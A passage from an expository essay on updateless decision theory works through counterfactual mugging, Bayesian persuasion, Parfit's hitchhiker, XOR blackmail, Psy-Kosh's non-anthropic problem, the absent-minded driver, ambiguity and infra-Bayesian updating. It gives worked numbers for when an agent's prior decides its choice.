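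Learning may also help agents coordinate. *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026) argues that updateless choice is the best way to exploit coordination that already exists between an agent's possible selves, but doesn't help to establish it between agents that have never thought about each other. Those agents have to start paying attention to some new computation, such as a shared contract, which probably breaks some of the properties that updateless agents want to keep. If this is right, an agent that froze its mathematical beliefs early would lose some opportunities to cooperate as well as some knowledge.

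### Whose beliefs to use

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts about making updateless choice computable, gives a rule for an agent whose earlier and later selves disagree about the effects of its actions. The agent uses its present beliefs for ordinary effects on the future. For effects on other branches, which Diffractor calls acausal, it uses the beliefs of the latest version of itself that did not yet know which branch would occur.

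Diffractor argues for the rule by eliminating the alternatives. A self in another branch can't bind the agent, and in mathematics there may be no fact about what that self would believe. A future self's beliefs aren't available yet. A past self that already knew the outcome would no longer care about the other branch. A more distant past self would rather commit later, with more information.

In the ordinary mugging, the latest self that didn't know the outcome is the agent at the fork, so Diffractor's rule uses the same odds as the equation in which P(a) cancels. If the agent only ever conditions one prior, an earlier self would give the same odds for what follows the fork. The rule makes a difference when the agent's probabilities change through thinking, because the two selves can then disagree, and the rule uses the odds of the later one, which has thought for longer. For a digit of pi,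 the agent would use the beliefs it held just before it learned the digit, including all the other mathematics it had worked out by then.

When knowledge arrives in stages, the rule has to be applied separately at each fork. After six reports of "tails", each with a one in ten chance of being wrong on heads, the agent is almost sure of the result but doesn't strictly know it. If it used this self's odds for the whole heads branch, it would put heads at one to a million and refuse to pay. But most heads worlds had already separated from the agent's history by then. Nine-tenths separated at the first report, when the report correctly said "heads", and for these the latest uncertain self is the one before any report. Another nine-hundredths separated at the second report, and so on. Counting each group from its own fork gives 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 and so on, which adds up to 1, matching the original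 odds of 1:1.

Diffractor treats the rule as a soft constraint. An agent may break a promise that was worth keeping when one life was at stake if the present situation turns out to matter far more than its earlier self imagined. The case for waiting also assumes that the earlier self doesn't expect the later one to misjudge the value of its options. This assumption can fail against an opponent who can see a commitment made now but isn't clever enough to foresee the agent's later decision. Committing early against such an opponent can be worth more than deciding later with better information.

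## Contracts, messages and promises

Everyone deals with people who act on what they expect others to do later. A trader pays out in one situation because she expects to collect in another, and a judge acts on a report because she trusts the person who made it. These expectations link branches, as Omega's forecast does. An updateless agent's choice depends on its prior under only some of these links, but it may act differently from an updating agent even when the prior makes no difference.

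### A trade between two summers

Suppose the coming summer will be either wet or dry, and an agent will have $100 in either case. In the spring, it can trade at *state prices*, the cost today of $1 that arrives only if a particular state of the world occurs. Both state prices are $0.50, so the agent can swap a dollar in a dry summer for a dollar in a wet one. Its utility is the natural logarithm of its money, so each extra dollar adds less utility.

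Let x be its money in a wet summer and y its money in a dry one. Swaps keep x + y at 200. If p is its prior probability of a wet summer, moving one more dollar from dry to wet gains about p/x and costs about (1 − p)/y. The agent stops swapping when these are equal, which gives

x / y = p / (1 − p).

An agent with a prior of 0.8 on a wet summer ends up with $160 if the summer is wet and $40 if it is dry. An agent with a prior of 0.5 makes no swap and has $100 either way. Given their priors, the first agent values the uncertain $160 or $40 as much as a certain $121, while the second values it only as much as a certain $80.

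Anyone who knows the terms can work out the agent's prior from how much money it has once the summer arrives, since p equals x/200. In counterfactual mugging, agents with priors of 0.1 and 0.9 both pay, because they can only hand over a fixed sum or refuse. Here the agent chooses the amount, so any difference in its prior changes how much it hands over. With a prior of 0.81, it would hand over $62 in a dry summer instead of $60. Weeks without rain don't change what it owes, though a forecast before the trade could have. Whether traders with inaccurate priors lose their wealth over many summers is a separate question.

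An updating agent would also agree to the swap in the spring. But once the summer turns out dry, handing over $60 leaves it with $40 instead of $100 and gains it nothing, so it needs a signed contract that a court will enforce. Without one, a trader who understands the agent won't promise it anything for a wet summer, and it has $100 either way, whatever its prior. A contract makes its money depend on its spring prior for as long as an updateless agent's does. Dependence on an old prior is therefore not unique to updateless agents. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has also paid for a judgement about probabilities that later events did not support.

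An updateless agent hands over the $60 in a dry summer without having signed a contract, as long as what the trader pays in a wet summer depends on what the agent would do in a dry one. If the trader can't tell whether the agent would pay, there is no such dependence and the agent keeps its money. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a general version of this behaviour. Its theory, a close relative of UDT, tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to choose the output with the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. They add that binding oneself takes foresight and can use up resources. In this trade, the updateless agent saves the cost of the contract.

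### A prosecutor who knows the truth

A link can also run through other people's beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor and the judge both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

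In the original story, the prosecutor chooses an investigation without knowing the truth, and the law makes him report its full result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) notes that the model is equivalent to one in which the sender of a message commits to a reporting rule before learning the truth. In that version, the prosecutor learns whether each defendant is guilty and then makes the report his rule prescribes. The table shows his best rule for 1,000 defendants.

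| Prior probability of guilt | Guilty people he reports as guilty | Innocent people he reports as guilty | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 700 (3/7) | 600 |
| 0.2 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 800 (1/4) | 400 |

In each row, half of the "guilty" reports are true, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The largest share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor can call guilty equals the prior odds of guilt, 0.3/0.7 or 0.2/0.8. If he called a larger share guilty, the judge would acquit everyone. He knows the truth in every case, yet the chance that he calls an innocent defendant guilty depends on a prior about defendants in general.

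The rule with a prior of 0.3 has the prosecutor say "innocent" about four of every seven innocent defendants, and he loses those convictions. If he chose again after learning the truth, he would say "guilty" instead, because that word gets convictions. But he would have the same reason to say it about every defendant, so the judge would learn nothing from it. Her probability of guilt would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit everyone, which would cut his convictions from 600 to none. Kamenica and Lin (2024) confirm in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that this is the only equilibrium when the prosecutor can't commit.

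An updateless prosecutor would keep to the rule without compulsion, provided the judge could tell that he was updateless. If her response to the word "guilty" didn't depend on his policy, he would have no reason to keep to it. Real institutions usually rely on compulsion. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court decision that obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence favouring the accused. They also show that the prosecutor can be free to hide results, as long as he can't fake them and the judge knows which investigation he chose. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) contains a related result, which requires that disclosing nothing lead to the action the sender likes least.

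Counting the reports can also be enough to keep the prosecutor to his rule. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender who can't commit to a test but can deviate only in ways that leave the overall frequency of each message unchanged. If the judge expects 600 "guilty" reports in every 1,000, the prosecutor can still change which defendants he calls guilty, but he gains nothing from it because he wants convictions and doesn't care who receives them. Under this constraint, an updating prosecutor would also follow the rule.

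Kamenica and Lin also prove that, apart from coincidental payoffs, commitment is valuable to a sender exactly when his best rule involves randomizing, as the prosecutor's does when he reports three in seven innocent people as guilty. To see why, suppose the best rule sent one fixed message in each state, but in some state the sender would rather send another message that the rule uses. He could improve the rule by sending that other message in that state with a small probability, too small to change how the receiver responds to it, so the rule would not have been the best one.

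If a sender's best rule doesn't require randomizing, the sender can choose each message after learning the truth and lose nothing. Kamenica and Lin find that, when the receiver has two actions and there are many states, this is the case for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. In the other three quarters, an updating sender does worse than an updateless one whose policy the receiver can foresee.

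### Whose prior sets the rule

The prosecutor and the judge shared a prior, but only the judge's prior affects the prosecutor's best rule here. Suppose the judge still thinks that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty but the prosecutor thinks that 90 per cent are. The judge acts on a "guilty" report only if the prosecutor calls at most three in seven innocent people guilty, and up to that limit every extra "guilty" report brings another conviction. The same rule therefore gets him the most convictions he can get among both the guilty and the innocent, whatever odds he assigns to the two groups. His prior changes only the conviction rate he expects, from 60 per cent to 94.

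The 3/7 therefore comes from the judge's prior. For the prosecutor, her prior is a fact about someone else, like the size of Omega's prize, and he can be wrong about it. If he uses 3/7 with a judge whose prior is 0.2, a "guilty" report raises her probability of guilt only to about 0.37, and she acquits everyone. If he uses 1/4 with a judge whose prior is 0.3, she convicts after a "guilty" report, but if 30 per cent of defendants are in fact guilty, he gets 475 convictions in 1,000 instead of 600. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies how a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, facing an experienced judge who does, can choose an investigation that works well despite his uncertainty.

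A sender's prior matters when a message helps in one branch and hurts in another. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives the three values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so without any news his effort is 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

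Her best experiment reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to about 1.83, because he considers 2 far more likely than 1. She expects an average effort of 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8, which is better than 1.7.

Compared with silence, this rule lowers the politician's payoff by 0.2 in the branch where the benefit is 1.5 and raises it by about 0.13 in the other branch. By the two-branch condition from the mugging, the rule beats silence if her own probability for 1.5 is below 0.4, which is the bureaucrat's figure. With a probability of 0.5, she would have preferred silence. If she commits to the rule and then learns that the benefit is 1.5, she will announce it even though his effort will then fall, because she chose the rule when she thought this result unlikely.

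### A ride out of the desert

A promise can link branches so that the prior has no effect. Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of an agent who is dying in the desert when a driver offers a ride into the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, so she gives the ride only if she believes the agent will pay. She detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

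Let s be the prior probability of getting stranded. An agent that would pay gets the ride 99 times in 100, so its expected loss if stranded is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that would refuse gets a free ride one time in 100 and otherwise stays in the desert, for an expected loss of $990,000. The policy of paying is therefore worth

s × (990,000 − 10,990) = 979,010s

more than refusing. In worlds where nobody strands the agent, its willingness to pay changes nothing, so s multiplies the whole difference. Someone who crosses deserts for a living and someone who never leaves town should adopt the same policy.

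An updating agent that has reached the city sees nothing to gain from paying, whatever the value of s. If it can foresee this in the desert, it can't honestly say that it would pay, and the driver leaves it there. The two agents act differently, but neither one's choice depends on its prior probability of getting stranded. Their results can also be compared by counting, without adopting a prior. About 99 of every 100 stranded agents that would pay reach the city, compared with about one of every 100 that would refuse. After a dry summer, by contrast, the agent that agreed to the swap just looks poorer than the one that didn't.

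If the driver is right with probability q, paying is better when q × 999,000 is greater than (1 − q) × 1,000,000, so q must be above about 0.50025. The agent's beliefs about her accuracy would therefore matter only if she were barely better than a coin toss.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a less sympathetic problem has the same structure. A predictor puts $1,000 in one transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second transparent box if and only if she predicts that the agent, seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Most people think the agent should pay the driver but take both boxes. The numbers don't justify treating the two problems differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these intuitions come from how each story is told. As with the desert, the prior probability of meeting such a predictor cancels out.

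### A letter about termites

In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, called XOR blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if it got a letter asking for money. She sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this. The demand is $1,000 in the original, but $100 here to make the case easier to compare with Omega's request.

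| House | Agent that would pay | Agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites (probability 1 − t) | Gets the letter and loses $100 | Gets no letter and loses nothing |
| Termites (probability t) | Gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 |

Paying costs an expected $100(1 − t) more than refusing, where t is the risk of termites. The difference is $99 when the risk is 1 per cent and $10 when it is 90 per cent. Refusing is best for every t below 1, because the agent's answer affects who gets the letter but not who has termites. This holds even if the predictor is fallible, since an agent that would pay loses $100 whenever a letter arrives and is just as likely to have termites.

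Evidential decision theory goes wrong here. An agent that has the letter concludes that the house is sound if it conditions on paying, and that the house has termites if it conditions on refusing. It prefers the first conclusion, so it pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* contains an earlier version in which an AI that trades stocks gets such a message about a possible scandal, demanding $100 million. Evidential reasoning prescribes paying, because paying would mean losing $100 million and refusing would mean a scandal that costs $150 million. The paper calls the payment a needless loss.

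Causal decision theory refuses to pay because paying cannot change whether the termites are already there, and an updateless agent refuses whatever the termite risk t. In this problem, both updating and updateless agents can therefore reach the right answer without settling on a value for t.

### Two muggings at once

In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, Omega instead asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. Let p again be the prior probability of heads.

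| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay on tails only | 10,000 | −100 | 10,100p − 100 |
| Pay on heads only | −100 | 10,000 | 10,000 − 10,100p |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying on both results beats never paying by $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so that comparison doesn't depend on p. Paying on both beats paying only on tails only if p is below 100/101, and it beats paying only on heads only if p is above 1/101. An agent therefore pays on both for every p between 1/101 and 100/101. An agent almost certain of heads should pay only on tails, which at p = 0.995 is worth $9,949.50, compared with $9,900 for paying on both.

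Each payment is a separate counterfactual mugging, in which the agent on one side of the toss pays and the agent on the other side collects. The two run in opposite directions, so both are worthwhile if the coin is fair or moderately biased. The limits on the bias are the mugging's threshold and the same threshold with the two sides of the coin swapped.

Defenders of updateless choice use this problem against the principle that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what it knows. An agent that followed this principle, and treated its answers to the two requests as independent, would refuse on both heads and tails and always end up with nothing. One reply is that the agent may expect the same reasoning to produce its answer on either result. Then, if it pays on heads, it can expect that it would also have paid on tails, and so that Omega will give it $10,000 now. It gains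 in the branch it is in and need not care about the other one. This reply seems right, so someone can pay here and still refuse in the ordinary mugging, where the agent gets nothing in the branch where it pays.

### A test for when the prior decides

These cases suggest that a link makes the prior decisive only if it trades a loss in one branch for a gain in another, and an observation separates the two.

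The two-branch condition from the mugging covered a single act. To compare any two policies, let s stand for the facts that the agent's policy doesn't influence, such as how the coin lands, whether the house has termites, or how well a driver reads people. Let D(s) be the utility of the first policy minus the utility of the second when the facts are s. The difference between their values under the prior is

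Σ_s P(s) × D(s).

If D(s) is never negative, the sum cannot be negative, so the first policy is at least as good under every prior. If D(s) is positive for some facts and negative for others, some priors favour the first policy and others favour the second.

Such a trade-off has a lasting effect only if an observation separates its two sides. Otherwise, later evidence can still shift the odds, as in the medical test.

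| Choice | Better if | Worse if | Prior at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to give up $60 in a dry summer for $60 in a wet one | Wet | Dry | p ≈ 0.66 |
| Announce whether the benefit is 1.5 | It isn't | It is | 0.4 for a benefit of 1.5 |
| Pay a driver who is never wrong | Stranded | Never | None |
| Refuse the termite letter | No termites | Never | None |
| Pay on both results instead of neither | Heads or tails | Never | None |
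| Pay on both results instead of tails only | Tails | Heads | p = 100/101 |

In the first row, the $60 swap is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the logarithms show that the agent should accept it if p is above about 0.66. When the agent can choose the amount, any change in p changes the amount it chooses.

In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the best choice depends on the prior, although the case resembles the termite letter. A blackmailer has a program that will publish information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent wires $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, and publication would hurt her as well, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If her predictions are always right, she never blackmails an agent that would refuse. Suppose instead that, with probability e, she wrongly predicts that such an agent will pay. A policy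 of refusing then costs the agent $999,000 more than paying when she errs and saves it $1,000 when she doesn't, so refusing is better only if e is below 0.001.

At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, an agent that refuses loses $900 on average and one that pays loses $1,000. At 0.11 per cent, the agent that refuses loses $1,100. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the second rate as 0.011 per cent, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.) An updateless agent that receives the blackmail letter and intends to refuse can infer that the blackmailer has made a mistake, but it still decides using its prior value of e. If one agent's prior probability of a mistake is 0.05 per cent and another's is 0.2 per cent, the first refuses and the second pays, and receiving the letter gives them no reason to agree.

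The prior chance of attracting a blackmailer cancels out, as the chance of getting stranded did. So one probability in a problem can have no effect on the agent's choice while another determines it.

### Keeping only the gains that need no prior

The prior plays no role in some links, so one might want to build an agent that departs from updating only for those. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says it is quite possible to construct theories that handle all-upside cases without accepting a loss in mixed-upside ones, and gives asymptotic decision theory as an example. He finds it plausible that the two kinds call for different mechanisms, because an agent can handle all-upside cases in a more objective way. He also doubts that any natural proposal would handle mixed-upside cases but not all-upside ones.

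The strictest version would depart from the choice an updating agent would make only for a policy that does at least as well whatever the facts are. That agent would pay a driver who predicts perfectly, refuse the termite letter and pay whichever way the coin lands in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. It would refuse Omega's request in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, so it would never lose money to benefit a branch it knows is not real.

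With a prior of 0.8 for a wet summer, the agent would also turn down the unsigned swap and settle for $100, when by its own reckoning it could have had a position worth a guaranteed $121. A contract could restore that gain, but only if the agent can sign it in time and a court will enforce it.

The agent also wouldn't pay the driver who is right 99 times in 100. When she is wrong, she leaves a payer in the desert and gives a refuser a free ride, so paying isn't better in every case. The agent could relax its rule to ignore unlikely exceptions, but it would then need a probability for them. Almost any prior would lead to the same decision about this driver, but the decision about the blackmailer would change if the probability of a mistake were 0.0011 instead of 0.0009.

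## Links made by copies and by the agent's own preferences

Omega, the trader, the judge and the driver all link branches by acting on what they expect the agent to do. Branches can also be linked without anyone predicting or relying on the agent's behaviour. Several people may have to give the same answer without knowing who else is answering, or an agent may care in one branch about what it would have received in another.

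### Ten people and one coin

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates a puzzle by Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong contributor. Ten people who want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person picked at random becomes a "decider", and on tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "nay", a charity gets $700 however the coin landed. If they all say "yea", it gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

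If the prior probability of tails is t, a policy of "yea" is worth 1,000t + 100(1 − t). That is 550 for a fair coin, so the group should agree beforehand on "nay". But learning that you are a decider is evidence for tails, because nine people in ten are deciders on tails and only one in ten on heads. A decider's probability of tails therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910.

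| Prior probability of tails | A decider's probability of tails | "Yea" by the decider's sum | "Yea" as a policy | "Nay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 550 | 190 | 700 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 815 | 370 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 910 | 550 | 700 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 959 | 730 | 700 |

"Yea" is the better policy when t is above 2/3, but the decider's calculation favours "yea" whenever t is above 2/11 (about 0.18). When t is between these values, people who trust that calculation will raise less money on average than people who follow the better policy.

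The figure of 910 is a correct average over deciders. In 100 rounds with a fair coin, a group that always says "yea" produces about 450 deciders who see the charity get $1,000 and about 50 who see it get $100, which averages to $910 per decider. This average counts each $1,000 round nine times, once for each decider. The charity, however, gets about $55,000 over the 100 rounds, and it would have got $70,000 from a group that always says "nay".

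One commenter's explanation is that the decider has forgotten the cases in which they were not chosen. Someone who isn't a decider gives tails a probability of 0.1, so they calculate an expected value of 190 for a "yea" from the others. Compared with "nay", a policy of "yea" therefore gains 210 if this person is a decider and loses 510 if they are not. With a fair coin the two cases are equally likely, so the two-branch condition from the mugging favours "nay", because 0.5 × 210 is less than 0.5 × 510. The branches are linked because the same reasoning produces the answer whether this person or someone else gives it.

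### Which evidence the deciders may use

Now suppose that all ten people first read the same report of the toss, which is right nine times in ten, and that the report is "tails". The probability of tails is again 0.9, but this time "yea" really is worth 910. A policy of saying "yea" after a report of tails and "nay" after a report of heads is worth 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 700 = 805.

Everyone has read the report, but only the deciders have been told that they are deciders. As with evidence that reaches the agent after Omega's toss, the test is whether the worlds at the other end of the link also contain the evidence. Shared reports change t in the ordinary way, and with enough of them, groups that started at 0.1 and 0.5 will reach the same answer. Private reports would eventually have the same effect, since nine deciders who had each seen hundreds of them would almost certainly agree. Psy-Kosh's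 link, unlike the link in the mugging, therefore preserves the coin's prior odds only against news about who has been chosen.

Another commenter corrects the decider's calculation by dividing the donation among the people who cause it. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are the policy values of 550 and 700 divided by five. Being a decider is nine times as likely on tails because tails has nine deciders and heads has one, and dividing the tails donation by nine removes that factor.

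Another correction keeps the donation undivided and changes the probability. However the coin lands, at least one of the ten is a decider, so the existence of a decider is no evidence about the toss, and the probability of tails stays at 0.5. Either correction gives the right answer. The 910 comes from counting nine deciders in the probability and then crediting each of them with the entire donation.

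Philosophers disagree about how people should set *self-locating* probabilities, which concern one's position in the world rather than what the world is like. An updateless agent can make its choices without settling that dispute. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that an agent following the updateless form of evidential decision theory makes the same choices whichever rule it uses to set these probabilities.

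Psy-Kosh devised the puzzle to show that a similar one about copies of a mind didn't depend on copying. In the original comment, *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and those who draw green make the choice. In the discussion that followed, Psy-Kosh held that a person with a green marble should believe in the mostly green bucket with probability 0.9, but that the payout rules may still require them to act as if they had never updated. This seems right, and the person should still use the 0.9 for a side bet on the bucket that pays only them.

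### Agents that cannot remember

The decider's sum and the policy's value both depend on the assumption that the other deciders will do what this one does. A decider who follows causal decision theory instead takes the others' answers as fixed. If the other eight deciders on tails would say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" is worth $70, because nothing is donated on tails if one decider dissents. If the others would say "nay", then "yea" is worth $10 and "nay" is worth $700. Each answer is therefore best when the others give it too, so no one in a group that expects "yea" has a reason to switch, even though "yea" raises $150 less on average than "nay".

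This is an instance of a general result about *memoryless* agents, whose acts depend only on what they currently observe. The same observation can occur in several situations, or several times in one world. Under any policy, each situation has a weight equal to the expected number of times the agent will be in it. If the policy is optimal ex ante, it prescribes only acts that a causal reasoner would choose if it used those weights as probabilities and took the policy as fixed everywhere else.

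We can prove this by moving a small probability ε from act a to act b at a given observation. To a first approximation, this changes the policy's value by ε times a sum over the situations in which that observation occurs. Each term is the situation's weight multiplied by how much better b is than a there. If the sum were positive, a small enough ε would raise the policy's value, so the policy would not have been optimal.

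The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced. A driver's route has two identical exits, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit expects 4c(1 − c) + c², which has a maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3.

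Under this policy the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so the probabilities of being at each are 0.6 and 0.4. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, if the driver follows the policy at the second, and 1 at the second exit, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are worth the same, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

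A memoryless agent can therefore condition on what it sees and still endorse the best policy, but conditioning won't always lead it to choose that policy. In Psy-Kosh's problem, "nay" passes the causal test at every value of t, and "yea" passes whenever t is above 1/16. Both pass between 1/16 and 1, so the test can't identify 2/3, the value of t at which the better policy changes. Something similar happened when Omega ran two copies of the agent and offered $100 for a payment of $101. If Omega pays only when both copies would pay, paying and refusing both pass the test, and the agent can tell that paying loses money only by using its prior to evaluate the whole policy.

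The result also applies to only some problems. It covers counterfactual mugging only if Omega forecasts by running the agent, and it assumes that every decider follows the same policy. Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory extends the approach to agents that aren't identical. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow it can obtain certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

### Caring about what would have happened

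Copies violate perfect recall or make it unclear who is choosing, but an agent's own preferences can link branches even when it acts alone and remembers everything. Suppose an investor scores a plan by its average payoff minus a tenth of the variance, with payoffs in thousands of dollars. A fair coin pays 10 on heads. On tails, the investor can take 2 for certain or a gamble that pays 5 or nothing with equal probability.

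| Plan for tails | Average | Variance | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 | 6 | 16 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Gamble | 6.25 | 17.19 | 4.53 | 1.875 |

Before the toss, gambling looks better. It raises the average payoff on tails and so narrows the gap between the heads and tails payoffs, which partly offsets the gamble's risk. After tails there is no gap left to narrow, and taking 2 looks better. If heads had paid 2 instead of 10, the investor would have planned to take the 2. So the original plan to gamble depends on the heads payment, which the investor knows after tails will never arrive.

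The agreement theorem assumes expected utility, and that assumption fails here because variance depends on the square of the average, and squaring multiplies payoffs on heads by payoffs on tails. If p is the prior probability of heads, the plan to gamble scores higher when p is above 5/31, or about 0.16. Of two investors who keep to their plans, one with a prior of 0.1 takes the 2 and one with a prior of 0.5 gambles. As in the mugging, no further report about the toss will make them choose alike, although here nobody predicted anything.

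As in problems with a predictor, the investor can't have both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. The investor must either let the 10 that heads would have paid affect the choice or abandon the plan. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 for keeping the plan. In his view, telling investors like this to ignore the branches that didn't occur imposes a separability that their preferences lack.

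### Unknown odds

An agent also departs from expected utility when it has no single probability for an event, a condition economists call *ambiguity*. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) adapts an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An investor is studying a drug company whose only product is in trials. She has solid evidence that the product has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but no information about how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance.

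Suppose she thinks the probability of good performance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2, and she judges each position by its lowest expected payoff over that range. Payoffs are in millions of dollars.

| Position | Regular | Good | Bad | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on regular, paid on bad as well | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bet on good, paid on bad as well | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
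| Bet on regular only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Bet on good only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.67 |

She prefers to bet on good if bad also pays, and on regular if it doesn't. No single set of probabilities could produce both preferences. If the company then announces that performance isn't bad, both pairs of positions reduce to the same choice between 10 on regular and 10 on good. To follow both earlier preferences, she would have to choose according to what she would have received had performance been bad.

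An agent must be neutral towards ambiguity if it is dynamically consistent and its preferences after every event of non-zero probability are consequentialist. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, credits this general result to Machina, McClennen, Epstein and Le Breton, and Ghirardato.

Hill thinks that this argument uses the wrong decision tree. In that tree, the investor expects to hear only whether performance is bad. She might instead think that the company could publish full results, or nothing. Her original choice would then be a plan for several possible announcements, and it need not match what she would choose after any one of them. Hill also proves that if the investor does expect just this announcement, and her plans fit her later preferences, her beliefs must have a special form that doesn't produce Ellsberg's pattern.

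After "not bad", the probability of regular performance lies between 0.4 and 2/3, and the probability of a "not bad" announcement lies between 1/2 and 5/6. The special form requires that the two can vary independently, so her probability of regular performance before the announcement would range from 0.2 to 0.56. She would then bet on regular in both cases, which removes the conflict, but her beliefs would no longer reflect the solid evidence that this probability is 1/3. Her starting beliefs would also have to change with what she expected the company to tell her, whereas a single prior works for any sequence of announcements.

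An agent that updates on ambiguous news can end up worse off than if it had not received the news. In an example from Bade, an event has a probability of 3/5, and a bet on it pays 1. The agent may instead bet against it, or take a lottery with a half chance of paying slightly less than 1. Before choosing, it gets one of two signals, "left" or "right", which depend both on the event and on a ball drawn from an urn of black and yellow balls in unknown proportion. After either signal, the probability of the event could be almost anything, so the agent chooses the lottery. Its expected payoff is then just under 0.5, compared with 0.6 from betting on the event without the signal.

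Bade proposes a compromise in which agents keep to their plans when they learn about the world but not when they learn the result of an independent coin toss. This protects the value of information and still lets ambiguity aversion show in people's choices.

### Keeping the weight of the branch and the value outside it

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed for agents that plan against the worst case, has an update rule that preserves dynamic consistency completely. The agent starts with a set of *environments*, each of which gives the probabilities of observations following any sequence of acts. After history h, it keeps three things for each environment e:

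- the environment as updated on h;
- λ, the probability that e gave to reaching h;
- b, the probability that e gave to not reaching h, multiplied by the expected utility in that case.

The agent then picks the act a with the highest value of

min over e of [λ_e × U_e(a | h) + b_e],

where U_e(a | h) is the expected utility of a in the updated environment. To work out b, it has to know what its policy prescribes where h doesn't occur, but not what it prescribes after h.

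With one environment and no linked branches, λ multiplies every act's value by the same positive number and b adds the same amount to each, so neither affects the choice, in line with the agreement theorem. If an act changes what happens elsewhere, as in the mugging, b differs between acts. At even odds, b is 5,000 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

λ and b matter when there is a set of environments, even though each environment on its own responds only to what the agent actually does. Here are the two extremes of the investor's set after the announcement that performance isn't bad.

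| Probability of good | λ | Probability of regular after the announcement | b if bad pays 10 | b if bad pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1.67 | 0 |

If bad would have paid 10, betting on regular scores 8.33 in the top row and 5 in the bottom row, while betting on good scores 6.67 in both. Good has the higher worst case, so she bets on good, as she planned. If bad would have paid nothing, the worst cases are 3.33 for regular and 1.67 for good, so she bets on regular, also as planned. Without λ and b, the worst cases would be 4 for regular and 3.33 for good whatever bad would have paid. She would then always bet on regular, breaking her plan to bet on good when bad would have paid 10.

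In Bade's example, an agent that will bet on the event after "right" does better to bet after "left" too, since that guarantees 0.6 overall and the lottery guarantees only about 0.3. But if the agent expects to take the lottery after "right", it does better to take the lottery after "left" as well, which guarantees about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for betting. Like the deciders who expect "yea", the agent can therefore settle on the worse plan, here taking the lottery both times. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans.

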